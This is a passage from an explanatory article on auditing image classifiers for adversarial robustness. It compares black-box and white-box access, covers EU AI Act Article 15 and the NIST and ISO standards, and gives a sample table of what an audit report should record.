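| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as probabilities or neuron activity |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any calculation on the model without copying its weights |
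| White-box | The weights, gradients and neuron activity, and the ability to train the model further |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results |

Casper and colleagues treat attacks guided by a model's probabilities as grey-box. By their definition, a search is a purely black-box audit of a classifier only if it uses nothing but the labels the classifier returns.

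"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that black-box tests depend too much on which inputs the auditor thinks of trying, and miss unusual failures. Auditors can't test the parts of a system separately, so they may not know whether an answer came from the model or from a filter in front of it. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. White-box access allows stronger attacks and lets auditors study some of what happens inside the network, while training data may help explain why the network learned a bad pattern.

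*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system. Such access works the same way for any kind of model and carries fewer risks than handing over the weights. The paper also says that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice, but that is true only if customers use the version the auditor tested and the operator doesn't treat the auditor's queries differently.

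Testing the complete system can show whether an attack works in practice, which access to the weights alone can't. Swearingen had the detector's file from a Flock camera but didn't learn from it that a wrap covering only a car's bodywork would fail on the road.

Black-box access is enough to refute a claim. If a company says that its classifier has a robust accuracy of at least 75% on 1,000 named photographs, an auditor can disprove this by producing failures on 251 of them within the stated limit. Having the weights might make those failures easier to find but wouldn't make them stronger evidence.

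Casper and colleagues have the better argument when an audit is meant to support a claim that a model is robust. On the Jacobian-regularised network, a query-only search with 5,000 queries per image left accuracy at 71.43%, but gradient attacks reduced it to nearly zero. An auditor supporting such a claim should therefore ask for white-box access, or at least de facto white-box access. The auditor should also run query-only searches, because Square Attack, which uses only queries, was the strongest attack on k-winners-take-all.

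### What the law and the standards ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate. Under a July 2026 amendment, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, including many face-recognition systems. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, they start on 2 August 2028.

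The article sets no perturbation limit, query budget or minimum robust accuracy, so a developer and an auditor could both read the law correctly and still disagree about what "appropriate" means. The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues at NIST defines shared terms for attacks and defences, but it is voluntary guidance and has no pass mark. ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, covers formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, which is closer to certification than to evolutionary search.

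### What to write down

With no agreed pass mark, readers can interpret an audit only if they know what the auditor did. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to report the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities, the accuracy without an attack, and every setting of the attacks. For a query-only audit of an image classifier, the main entries might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Complete service, version 4.2, with query monitoring switched off for the auditor |
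| Inputs | 1,000 photographs chosen at random from last year's customer images |
| Goal and limit | Any wrong label; at most 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale per pixel value |
| Feedback | Top five labels, with scores rounded to two decimal places |
| Query budget | 10,000 per photograph for each method |
| Search methods | Square Attack, CMA-ES and HopSkipJump, each from five random starts |
| Controls | Random patterns of equal strength; the same searches on an undefended network |
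| Results | Accuracy without an attack, and the outcome of every search on every photograph |
| Repairs | Results of fresh searches after retraining |

If the operator wouldn't switch off the monitoring, the results describe the model and its monitor together, and the report should give the number of refused queries.

The wording of the result matters as much as the settings. Another auditor can check the statement "Three search methods found no adversarial input for 600 of 1,000 photographs, with 10,000 queries each." Reporting this result as "The system is 60% robust" would present an upper bound as an estimate, which a better search could prove wrong.
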